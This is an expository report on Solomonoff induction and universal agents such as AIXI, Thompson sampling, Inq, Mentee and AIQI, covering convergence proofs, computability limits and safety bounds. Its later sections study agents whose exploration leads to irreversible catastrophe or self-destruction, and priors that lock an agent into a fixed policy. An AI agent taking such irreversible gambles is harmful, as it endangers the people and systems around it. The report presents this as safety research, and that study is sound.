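Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, used a mixture over a class that a program can list and that includes all the computable measures. A measure is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities for finite strings to any precision. Levin needed a larger class because no program can list exactly the computable measures, since it can't tell in general whether another program will always produce an answer.

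A *semimeasure* assigns the empty string a value of at most 1, and every string a value at least as large as the sum of the values of its two one-bit extensions. Probability can therefore be lost as strings grow. For example, suppose a machine reads random coin flips and writes bits, but may stop writing. The probability that its output begins with a given string is a semimeasure, and the probability lost at that string is the chance that the output stops there. A semimeasure is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate each of its values from below with increasing numbers, without having to bound the error. We can approximate the machine's semimeasure this way by simulating the machine on more and more flip sequences and for more and more steps.

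Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that approximates the semimeasure ν from below. We fix a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the numbers 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most 1. The *universal mixture* M gives each string s the value

M(s) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(s),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves the weight. M is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it mixes. Up to a constant factor, M(s) is also the probability that a universal computer writes an output beginning with s when its program consists of random coin flips.

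### From a short program to few errors

Since M is a sum of nonnegative terms, it is at least as large as each of them. For every computable environment μ and every string s,

M(s) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(s).

This property is called *dominance*, and the error bound follows from it.

The simplest case is an environment that always produces the same stream. By dominance, M assigns every initial segment of that stream a probability of at least 2^(−K). This probability is the product of the probabilities M assigns to the successive bits. If M assigns the true next bit probability q, its error 1 − q is at most ln(1/q), so the errors add up to at most K ln 2. For a stream with a 100-bit program, the total is at most 69.3, so M assigns the true next bit a probability below 1/2 at no more than 138 steps.

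For environments that involve chance, we need the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected value of ln(μ(s)/M(s)) under μ, where s is the first n bits.

1. By dominance, μ(s)/M(s) never exceeds 2^(K(μ)). The divergence is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, whatever n is.
2. The probability of a string is a product of next-bit forecasts, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum. The divergence over n bits is therefore the sum of the expected divergences between the two forecasts at each step.
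3. If the environment gives a 1 probability p and M gives it q, the divergence between these forecasts is at least 2(p − q)². If M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, this still holds, because adding the missing probability to the forecast for 0 would only reduce the divergence.

The expected squared error, summed over all steps, is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2. For a 100-bit environment this is about 35. Each error above 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of steps with such errors is at most about 3,500. Since the sum is finite, M's errors tend to zero with probability one under μ.

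Solomonoff proved this bound in 1978. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that the total error, measured by squared Hellinger distance, exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by more than c with probability at most e^(−c/2). In the 100-bit example, the chance of a total above 84 is less than one in a thousand. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, M's forecasts about the whole future also converge to those of μ.

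The bound limits the number of large errors but not when they occur. For example, a short program can write 0s until some very late position, then a single 1, then 0s forever. M will be almost certain of another 0 when the 1 appears.

### Random streams on which M fails

In a computable environment μ, M fails only on a set of streams with probability zero. M can also be used to define randomness, since Levin proved that a stream is Martin-Löf random relative to μ exactly when the ratio M(s)/μ(s) stays below some fixed bound for all its initial segments s. This gives some reason to expect M to succeed on every Martin-Löf random stream. According to Hutter and Muchnik, two earlier publications contained a mistaken proof that it does.

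Hutter and Muchnik constructed a counterexample with a fair coin as the environment. A lower semicomputable semimeasure is *universal* if it dominates all the others, each up to a constant factor. Take a universal M and build a stream α one bit at a time. The n-th bit is 0 if M assigns the resulting string at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. M assigns at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ to the two possible strings together, so if the string ending in 0 gets more than 2⁻ⁿ, the one ending in 1 gets less. M therefore never assigns an initial segment of α more than the fair coin does, so α is random relative to the fair coin.

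Streams can be ordered as binary numbers, with smaller ones to the left. Let ν(s) be the fair-coin probability that a stream begins with s and lies to the left of α. A program can approximate ν from below, because its estimates of α only move right as its approximation of M improves. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, every stream that matches α up to that point and then has a 1 lies to the right of α. After such a prefix, ν assigns conditional probability 1 to the next bit being 0, while the fair coin assigns it one half.

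This certainty affects the forecasts of a mixture that gives ν enough weight. Since α is random, it contains a 0 followed by a 1 infinitely often. Just before each such 0, ν gives the string seen so far at least a quarter of the probability that a fair coin gives it. A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is universal because it gives M positive weight. At each of these points, the mixture gives a 0 probability at least 2/3, so its forecasts do not converge to one half.

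Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal semimeasure avoids this problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random streams.

Hutter and Muchnik built a non-universal mixture W that, unlike M, succeeds on every Martin-Löf random stream of every computable environment. Its list of components is narrower than M's and contains all the computable measures, plus some semimeasures that lose very little probability up to a certain length and give longer strings none. The semimeasure ν isn't on the list because it loses a fixed, uncomputable share of its probability. M's failures on random streams thus come from including semimeasures that don't describe any environment.

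If success means matching the forecasts of a fair coin, both predictors fail on topologically typical streams. Any finite string followed by 0s forever is a computable stream, so after enough 0s both M and W give another 0 a probability above 0.9. In the Banach–Mazur game, Player II can append that many 0s on every turn, so on a residual set of streams the forecasts differ from one half by more than 0.4 infinitely often. This is hardly a defect, since a very long run of 0s is a good reason to start doubting that the coin is fair.

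### Environments without a program

If we allow every environment, computable or not, M learns only a meager set of them. Belot's proof for ordinary forecasters also applies to M, because we can modify environments so that their chances differ from M's forecasts. This doesn't contradict the error bound, because no program can compute the chances in the environments M fails to learn.

M still learns many environments that aren't computable. Suppose a coin has a bias near one half that no program can calculate. The uniform prior over biases is computable, so M gives it positive weight. If describing that prior takes 100 bits, M's total expected squared error over the first million tosses is at most about 38, compared with 35 for a computable environment with a 100-bit description. The extra 3 arises because the uniform prior doesn't specify the coin's bias. This extra error grows only logarithmically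 with the number of tosses, so large errors become rare. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives similar bounds for many models with finitely many parameters.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) extends this to computable models in which many parameter settings can give the same probabilities. The result requires, among other conditions, that the set of parameters be bounded and that outcome probabilities stay above some positive minimum. For each such model, the paper constructs a single program that picks a rough region of parameters at random, then narrows it as it writes more data. The program gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability a Bayesian using the model would assign. By dominance, M gives the data at least a fraction of the Bayesian's probability that doesn't depend on the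 data or its length.

### Why no program can compute M's forecasts

M learns every computable environment with probability one, so it has no failures in that class. But nobody can calculate its forecasts exactly. A program can approximate M(s) from below, but the forecast for a 1 after s is M(s1)/M(s), where s1 is s followed by a 1. As the approximations improve, the numerator and denominator both grow, so the ratio can go up or down.

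Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that M's forecasts are not even lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a shorter proof that he first published in 2019. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. It could then search for a number of 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above one half. The program writes that many 1s, then a 0, and repeats the search. Each search must succeed, because what the program has written so far, followed by only 1s, is a computable stream. The stream the program writes is also computable, but M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts the error bound.

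A program can still produce a sequence of guesses that approaches each forecast, but it can't determine how close the latest guess is. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using M would have to stop at some point and act on the current guess. If a program determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer learns every computable environment. If no program could determine when to stop, it isn't clear in what sense the forecasts can be obtained.

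A mixture of only the computable measures would also learn every computable environment. Hutter and Muchnik proved that its forecasts converge on all Martin-Löf random streams, as W's do. They also note that no program can approximate this mixture even in the limit, so M is closer to being computable. Sterkenburg considers this a weak reason to prefer M. Once we give up on computing the forecasts, the mixture of genuine measures is simpler and makes a more natural assumption about the source of the data.

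### Computable predictors fail on typical computable streams

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable stream. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, and he thought that a universal method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it and always write the bit with the lower predicted probability. The resulting stream is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

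Putnam's argument produces one failure for each predictor. We can ask whether failures are typical among computable streams by using effectively meager sets, which Kurt Mehlhorn introduced in 1973. A set is effectively meager if it can be split into a sequence of pieces such that a single program, given n and any finite string, can extend the string to avoid the n-th piece. According to Belot, L. Lisagor showed that a set is effectively meager exactly when Player II has a computable winning strategy in the Banach–Mazur game for it.

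Lance Fortnow and colleagues proved in 1998 that the computable streams on which a computable predictor eventually stops making mistakes form an effectively meager set. Belot showed that this remains true if the predictor may keep making mistakes, as long as the fraction of its predictions that are wrong tends to zero. His proof is for predictors that name the next bit, but it also works for predictors that give probabilities for it.

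A computable predictor p succeeds on a stream if the probability it gives to the actual next bit tends to 1, except at steps whose share of all steps tends to zero. A bit is a *surprise* if p gave it a probability of at most 0.55.

1. A program can extend any string with a surprise. It computes p's probability for a 1 to within 0.05, then writes 1 if the result is at most 0.5 and writes 0 otherwise.
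2. Let Nₙ be the set of computable streams that have fewer than n initial segments in which at least half of the bits are surprises.
3. Given n and a string of k bits, the program appends k + n surprises. After the first k of these, at least half of all the bits are surprises, and this stays true after each of the next n. Every stream that begins with the extended string therefore lies outside Nₙ.
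4. If p succeeds on a stream, the share of surprises tends to zero, so at least half of the bits are surprises in only finitely many initial segments. The stream therefore belongs to Nₙ for some n.

So the computable streams on which p succeeds are effectively meager. If the program starts with the empty string and appends surprises forever, it produces the kind of stream Putnam described.

Belot proves a similar result for computable environments that involve chance. Every computable forecaster learns only an effectively meager set of computable environments, even in the weakest of the three senses of learning.

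Computable predictors can still learn many streams despite these results. By a theorem of Jānis Bārzdiņš, a single computable predictor can eventually predict every stream in a set without error exactly when one computable limit on resources, such as running time, is enough to compute every stream in the set, apart from finitely many bits of each. For example, one predictor can learn all the streams whose n-th bit some program can calculate within n¹⁰ steps for all but finitely many n. Effectively typical streams exceed every such limit infinitely often. Someone who thinks only quickly computable patterns occur in practice has little reason to worry about failures on other streams.

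The result also holds only for predictors that always give an answer. Call a stream *self-describing* if it begins with k ones and a 0, and the k-th program in some standard list generates the whole stream. A predictor can wait for the first 0, read off k, and run that program to get all the later bits. This works on every self-describing stream, but on other streams the predictor might wait forever for a program that never produces the next bit. Fortnow and colleagues showed that the self-describing streams are not effectively meager. Suppose Player II uses a computable strategy in the Banach–Mazur game. Player I opens with k ones and a 0, then always plays a single 0. For some k, the k-th program simulates this game, including the opening with k ones, and so generates the resulting stream. Therefore no computable strategy for Player II can prevent a self-describing stream.

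### Sterkenburg's case against a universal prior

Sterkenburg reads the work of Solomonoff and Levin as an attempt to escape Putnam's argument by enlarging the class of priors. A similar enlargement works for computable functions. No computable list contains exactly the functions that always return a value, but there is a computable list of all the functions that programs compute, including programs that run forever on some inputs. The lower semicomputable semimeasures are the larger class for priors, and M is a universal member of it. But prediction requires conditional probabilities, and those of M fall outside the corresponding class of predictors.

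We might weaken the requirement again to allow any predictor whose forecasts a program can approximate in the limit. Putnam's argument then applies to programs that can consult the answer to the halting problem. Sterkenburg notes that the same difficulty recurs at every higher level. He concludes that no prediction method is universal and that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions.

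Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that it makes only one mild assumption, that the data come from some computable source, with no limit on its running time or memory. Hutter argues that countable classes of environments are large enough for philosophical and computational purposes, and he regards Solomonoff's class as suitable for all problems of induction. Sterkenburg answers that computability is still a substantive assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. He quotes Schervish, who remarked that nature was not, as far as he knew, bound by the computability restrictions that statisticians face.

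Any given forecaster learns only a meager set of environments, so every assumption that guarantees success for some forecaster restricts us to a meager set. The meagerness of the set of computable environments therefore doesn't show that computability is a strong assumption. Putnam's argument is more damaging because it shows that a computable predictor can fail even if the world is computable. A stream that defeats the predictor needs a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own, so M's weights don't make such a stream vastly less probable than one that follows the predictor's forecasts. However, producing the stream requires a process that runs or imitates the predictor, and most natural processes don't do this.

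M also has a different guarantee that holds on every stream and so has no failure set. Suppose a forecaster loses log₂(1/q) points whenever it gave probability q to the bit that occurred. By dominance, M's total loss never exceeds that of a computable predictor by more than the length in bits of the shortest program for that predictor's probabilities, even on streams where M's forecasts never settle. For Sterkenburg, however, it matters that M is not one of the computable predictors it is compared with. If those are the only methods anyone could use, M shows how well a method could do, but it is not the best of them.

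The choice of programming language also matters. The lengths of an environment's shortest programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe in one language might take a million in another, which would raise the bound on M's total squared error from about 35 to about 350,000. All universal mixtures learn the same computable environments in the end, whichever language they use. But people would have to use computable approximations, and Sven Neth argued in 2023 that two of these need not converge to the same forecasts, even in a computable environment.

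Sterkenburg also points out that M would learn every computable environment with any positive weights on the same semimeasures, not just weights that favor simplicity, because an environment's weight affects only the size of its error bound. He applies this to recent attempts to explain why neural networks succeed. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a common compression method, and suggested a connection with the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg replies that a bias toward one kind of compressible data is still a restrictive assumption, and that we need to find out which data it suits. A trained network that predicts bits is a computable predictor, so it learns only an effectively meager set of computable streams, however closely its bias resembles M's.

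## AIXI and other agents that act

An agent's actions affect the data it receives, unlike a predictor's forecasts. An agent that never takes a particular action never observes what would have followed it. Guarantees for predictors therefore apply only partly to agents that act, and the best-known failures of these agents occur in environments to which their priors give positive weight.

### Maximizing reward under a universal mixture

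AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions that maximize expected reward. At each step, the agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives a *percept*, which is an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each percept after each history of actions and percepts. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action after each history.

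The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expected total of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If γ is the discount factor and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the coming rewards, the value is the expectation of

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

With γ = 0.9, the next 22 steps carry about nine tenths of the weight.

Let ν(e ‖ a) be the probability that environment ν returns the percepts e if the agent takes the actions a. The universal mixture for acting agents is

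ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e ‖ a),

where the sum runs over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and every weight w(ν) is positive. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it, AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value in ξ. It takes into account what it would learn from each action, but only so far as the knowledge would bring it more reward.

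### An action the agent never tries

Once we fix a policy, each environment generates histories much as a source generates bits. The mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times its probability in the true environment μ, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the agent's forecasts about the whole future merge with the true probabilities as long as it keeps following the policy. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore converges to the true value with probability one in the true environment. The argument doesn't cover actions that the policy doesn't take.

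Suppose an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, or switch permanently to a new action. The new action always gives a reward of 1 in one environment, which has prior weight 0.3, and always gives 0 in the other, which has prior weight 0.7. Switching has an expected reward of 0.3 per step, so the agent stays with the safe action. That action gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent's probabilities never change and it never switches. If the first environment is the true one, the agent loses half of the attainable reward with certainty, even though it correctly predicts every reward it receives.

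Belot's agent and a forecaster who is certain of being calibrated both assign probability zero to their own failure. But the agent here assigns probability 0.3 to missing something better, and accepts that chance because switching looks worse. Its failure is therefore not a null event, and the example does not involve topology.

The example doesn't need irreversibility, which only makes it simpler. If the agent could go back to the safe action after one bad reward, trying the new action once would have a value of 0.3 + 0.35γ. This exceeds 0.5 when γ is above 4/7, so a patient enough agent would try it. But at any fixed γ, the agent never tries the new action if its prior probability of being good is low enough. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/11. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) remarks that Bayesian agents can fail to become optimal even in a finite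 class of deterministic environments that all have positive prior weight.

### When exploration stops

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent's policy, both based on the gap between the policy's value and the best value still attainable from the current history. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if this gap tends to zero in every environment of the class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average over time does. In environments that involve chance, the convergence must happen with probability one in the true environment.

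Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His refutation covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over computable environments.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how exploration can stop. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else always gives 0. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B always giving 0, 1/4 to B giving 1 from the start, and ever smaller probabilities to later starting steps. With γ = 0.9, trying B at the first step and falling back on A if it gives 0 has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking A, so the agent explores at first. But if it tries B at step 100 or later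 and gets 0, its probability that B will always give 0 is at least 102/103. Another try then has a value below 0.46, so the agent never makes one. So there is a last step at which the agent would try B if every earlier try had given 0. If B starts giving 1 after that step, the agent receives 0.5 forever although 1 is available, and every such environment has positive prior weight.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, if the discounting is computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, and let γ = 0.9. Each time a policy plays "down" three times in a row, its value at the start of the run is at least 0.13 below the optimum. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some time T. A second environment is identical except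 that, after T, three "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at or below 0.5, while always playing "down" would give at least 0.729.

They also show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because a program can run the policy and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy would not choose. For some discount functions whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. The agent would have to explore for periods comparable in length to its whole past, which would take up too large a share of its life. For geometric discounting, however, they construct a weakly optimal but incomputable policy by adding bursts of exploration to a planner like AIXI.

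### Priors that enforce a policy

Orseau's result left open whether AIXI might do well on simpler problems. Leike and Hutter proved that its success on them depends entirely on its prior, even if that prior gives every environment in the class positive weight.

Take any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The *dogmatic prior* is

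ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

with the rest of the weight, just under one half when ε is small, unassigned. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no data can shift weight between them. The posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε). A deviation is therefore never worth more than ε/(1 + ε). As long as ξ gives continued obedience a value above ε, the agent obeys.

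For example, π might predict only every third bit correctly and earn an average reward of 1/3. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI imitates π and does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes the problem, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

Solomonoff induction is much less sensitive than AIXI to this change of prior. With ε = 0.01, every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its original weight in ξ′. A 200-fold loss of weight would raise the predictor's bound on total expected squared error by about 2.6. The same change can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose expected rewards aren't close to zero, instead of behaving sensibly. A predictor's data eventually outweigh its prior, but an agent that expects low rewards for deviating from its policy never collects the data that would correct its expectations.

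Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of prior. They also show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality was once counted in AIXI's favor, but this result means it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. The construction of ν relies on ξ belonging to its own class of environments, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to classes that don't contain their own mixture. The adapted proof pairs each environment with a copy that punishes deviations from π, and gives the copy far more weight.

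### Acting on a sampled environment

One repair is to make the agent act on possibilities it considers unlikely. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random from its posterior. The agent follows the best policy for that environment until discounting makes later rewards unimportant, then draws again.

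They prove that, in every environment with positive prior weight, the expected gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value tends to zero. A dogmatic prior can only delay this, because the true environment keeps a positive share of the posterior and so the agent keeps sampling it. The gap itself need not tend to zero. If exploring takes two steps in a row, the agent may continue an experiment after the first step even when it would do better to abandon it. In one example with γ = 0.9, the agent does this infinitely often and loses at least 0.045 in value each time.

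In the example with the irrevocable switch, each draw has a 0.3 probability of selecting the environment where the new action is good. After ten draws, the chance that the agent hasn't switched is below 3 percent.

| Policy | Final reward per step if the new action is good | Final reward per step if it is bad | Average under the prior | Asymptotically optimal in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal: never switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
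| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | yes |
| Knowing the environment in advance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | yes |

Thompson sampling passes the test in the bad environment because, once it is stuck with a reward of 0, it can't do any better. The test compares the agent with what it can still achieve, so mistakes it can't undo don't count against it.

A stricter standard is *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from mistakes and its horizon doesn't grow too fast. Even recoverable mistakes can lose a lot of reward. In another of their examples, with illustrative numbers, one lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 pulls the first lever forever and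 loses 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 500 worthless levers on average before it finds the best one.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof they cited covers only deterministic policies. A randomized policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to construct Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, provided its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring tends to zero.

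### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In a 2020 paper, Cohen and the same two colleagues showed what such an agent does in a dangerous world. They call an event *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps reaching situations, recognizable by a program, in which some computable policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed positive probability. They assume that no policy can approach maximal reward forever in the true environment, and prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one every event either happens or stops being accessible. The agent's destruction is one such event, so the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. They call an agent in the second state *incapacitated*, since an agent that can no longer do anything to destroy itself has usually lost most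 of its abilities.

The proof has two parts.

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only finitely often, although the occasion for it keeps recurring. A computable environment could match the true one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and pay maximal rewards forever after that. The agent's history is the same in both environments, and in the second it keeps missing the best possible outcome. This contradicts its optimality, so it must carry out the plan infinitely often.
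2. If each attempt has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/1,000, the agent survives 10,000 attempts with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

They prove a similar result for weak optimality. They also note that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore in this way even if the assumption about rewards fails. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, and being bothered that he could never settle the question. Because he didn't jump to find out, he already fell short of asymptotic optimality.

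The hypothetical environment in the first part resembles a move in the Banach–Mazur game because it only has to be consistent with finite data, however improbable it is. Under asymptotic optimality, as with topological size, every such possibility counts equally. AIXI instead weights the possibilities by probability, so it can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. This argument defends AIXI only if its prior is sensible, because a dogmatic prior makes it avoid harmless actions just as much.

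Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state back to any other. Cohen and colleagues instead propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help, provided that its horizon is bounded and its priors give positive weight to the true environment and to the mentor's policy. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be someone we trust not to explore recklessly. The guarantee covers reward but doesn't rule out harm, because when Mentee isn't deferring, it chooses whatever looks best under its posterior, which could be an irreversible gamble. Later pessimistic agents add protection against this.

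### Universal agents that can model each other

All of these guarantees require positive prior weight on the true environment, which is harder to arrange when the environment contains other universal agents. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate. AIXI itself isn't computable, so it lies outside its own class of environments, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*. When two AIXIs play a game, neither is therefore guaranteed to give the other any prior weight.

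Recent work supplies the missing weight with a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that may themselves consult it. Such questions can be paradoxical. For example, a program might use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The class of hypotheses can then include everything that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. This class contains the agent's own policy and other agents that use the same oracle, so each gets positive weight.

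*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents that regard themselves as part of the world. Such an agent has a prior over whole universes, including its own behavior, and predicts its own actions along with its percepts. If the true universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even while the other agents are still learning. A universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents, so an agent whose prior favors short descriptions treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of an embedded agent can therefore cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory.

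Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same device for AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. For each action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward it will receive over a fixed number of steps. It usually picks the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally picks one at random. These predictions depend on AIQI's own future behavior, which depends on its predictions, so its prior must give positive weight to a hypothesis that describes AIQI itself. A reflective oracle makes this possible. With probability one, the gap between AIQI's value and the best attainable value then eventually stays below any tolerance chosen in advance. If several such agents interact, they approach a Nash equilibrium to within the tolerance. The proof also repairs an earlier argument for Self-AIXI, an agent that models both its environment and itself, provided Self-AIXI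 also takes occasional random actions.

AIQI depends on learning from its own behavior even more than AIXI does. If another policy generates the data, AIQI may learn which actions are best for that policy rather than for itself. AIXI, by contrast, eventually acts optimally on such data whenever any policy can.

Exploration is dangerous for AIQI even though it is model-free, because it never stops taking random actions and some mistakes are permanent. For a tolerance of 0.1 with γ = 0.9, the proof allows at most one random step in a thousand. At that rate, if there are two actions and one is always fatal, AIQI picks the fatal one by chance about once in 2,000 steps. Any catastrophe that remains accessible, in the sense of Cohen and colleagues, will happen with probability one.

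No program can compute the oracle, because a predictor that used it could learn every computable stream, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can do that. The construction therefore proves that universal agents can consistently give each other positive weight, but it doesn't prove that any agent we could build gives positive weight to the agents it will meet.

### Typical environments for acting agents

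None of the failures so far depends on topology, but we can still ask in which environments an acting agent typically succeeds. We count two environments as close if they give nearly the same probabilities to every percept after all histories up to some large length. The following derivation is this report's own and adapts Belot's argument about forecasters. It applies to any rule for forecasting the next percept from the history and the current action, such as AIXI's mixture, and assumes for simplicity that there are only two percepts.

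Given any environment, we can build a new one that keeps its probabilities for the first N steps. After that, as in Belot's proof, the new environment gives probability 0.9 to whichever percept the forecaster considers less likely, but it does so after every history, whatever the agent does. Each forecast after step N is therefore off by at least 0.4. There are only finitely many histories up to any later step T, so in every environment close enough to the new one, the forecasts between steps N and T are off by at least 0.3 on all of those histories. The rest of Belot's argument applies unchanged.

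An agent therefore learns to predict its percepts in only a meager set of environments, even if we allow exceptions at a vanishing share of steps. The construction doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so no method of exploring can help. This result is consistent with the guarantee for environments of positive weight, because there are only countably many of them and any countable set of environments is meager.

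The same method works for reward. Suppose that after step N the environment gives a reward of 1 for whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to choose, and 0 for the other. The best attainable value is 1, and the policy's value is at most 0.5. Because distant rewards hardly count, every close enough environment also keeps the gap between these values above 0.25 for as many steps as we like. So for any fixed policy, the set of environments in which it is even weakly asymptotically optimal is meager. This applies to Inq, which is strongly optimal in every computable environment.

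The method is not useful for safety because it gives the same result for every policy. Suppose one percept signals a catastrophe. We can change any environment after step N so that this percept appears whatever the agent does, and in every close enough environment it still appears with probability near one under every policy. In a typical environment, the catastrophe therefore happens with probability one, whether the agent is cautious or reckless. Distinguishing these agents would require a result about harm that some available policy avoids, or about harm within a limited time, and the derivation establishes neither. It also does not show how much more reward one policy earns than another in the environments where both fall short of the optimum.

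## Bounds on harm that need the true environment in the prior

In a topologically typical environment, a catastrophe eventually happens whatever the agent does, so a useful safety guarantee has to assume something about the environment. Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the prior gives the true environment a positive weight w. If it does, harm stays within some bound with high probability. The smaller w is, the more cautious the agent has to be.

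### A floor under the weight of the truth

The posterior weight of the true environment μ can fall when the data happen to fit a rival better, but it is unlikely ever to fall far. Let μ(x) be the probability of the data x in the true environment, and ξ(x) their probability under the agent's whole mixture. After the agent has seen x, the posterior weight of μ is wμ(x)/ξ(x), so its reciprocal is

(1/w) × ξ(x)/μ(x).

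The next observation is e with probability μ(xe)/μ(x), and the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) then becomes ξ(xe)/μ(xe). The expected new ratio is therefore the sum of ξ(xe)/μ(x) over the observations that can occur. That sum is at most ξ(x)/μ(x), so the ratio never rises on average.

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if a nonnegative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this by treating the reciprocal as a share price. Suppose we buy one share and sell it once the price has multiplied by 1/δ. If that happened with probability above δ, we would make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

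The reciprocal of the posterior weight starts at 1/w. So with probability at least 1 − δ in the true environment, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δw. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹. Statisticians also use this bound because it holds at all times at once. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies Ville's inequality to the same prior-to-posterior ratio to construct sets of parameter values that contain the true value at every step with high probability.

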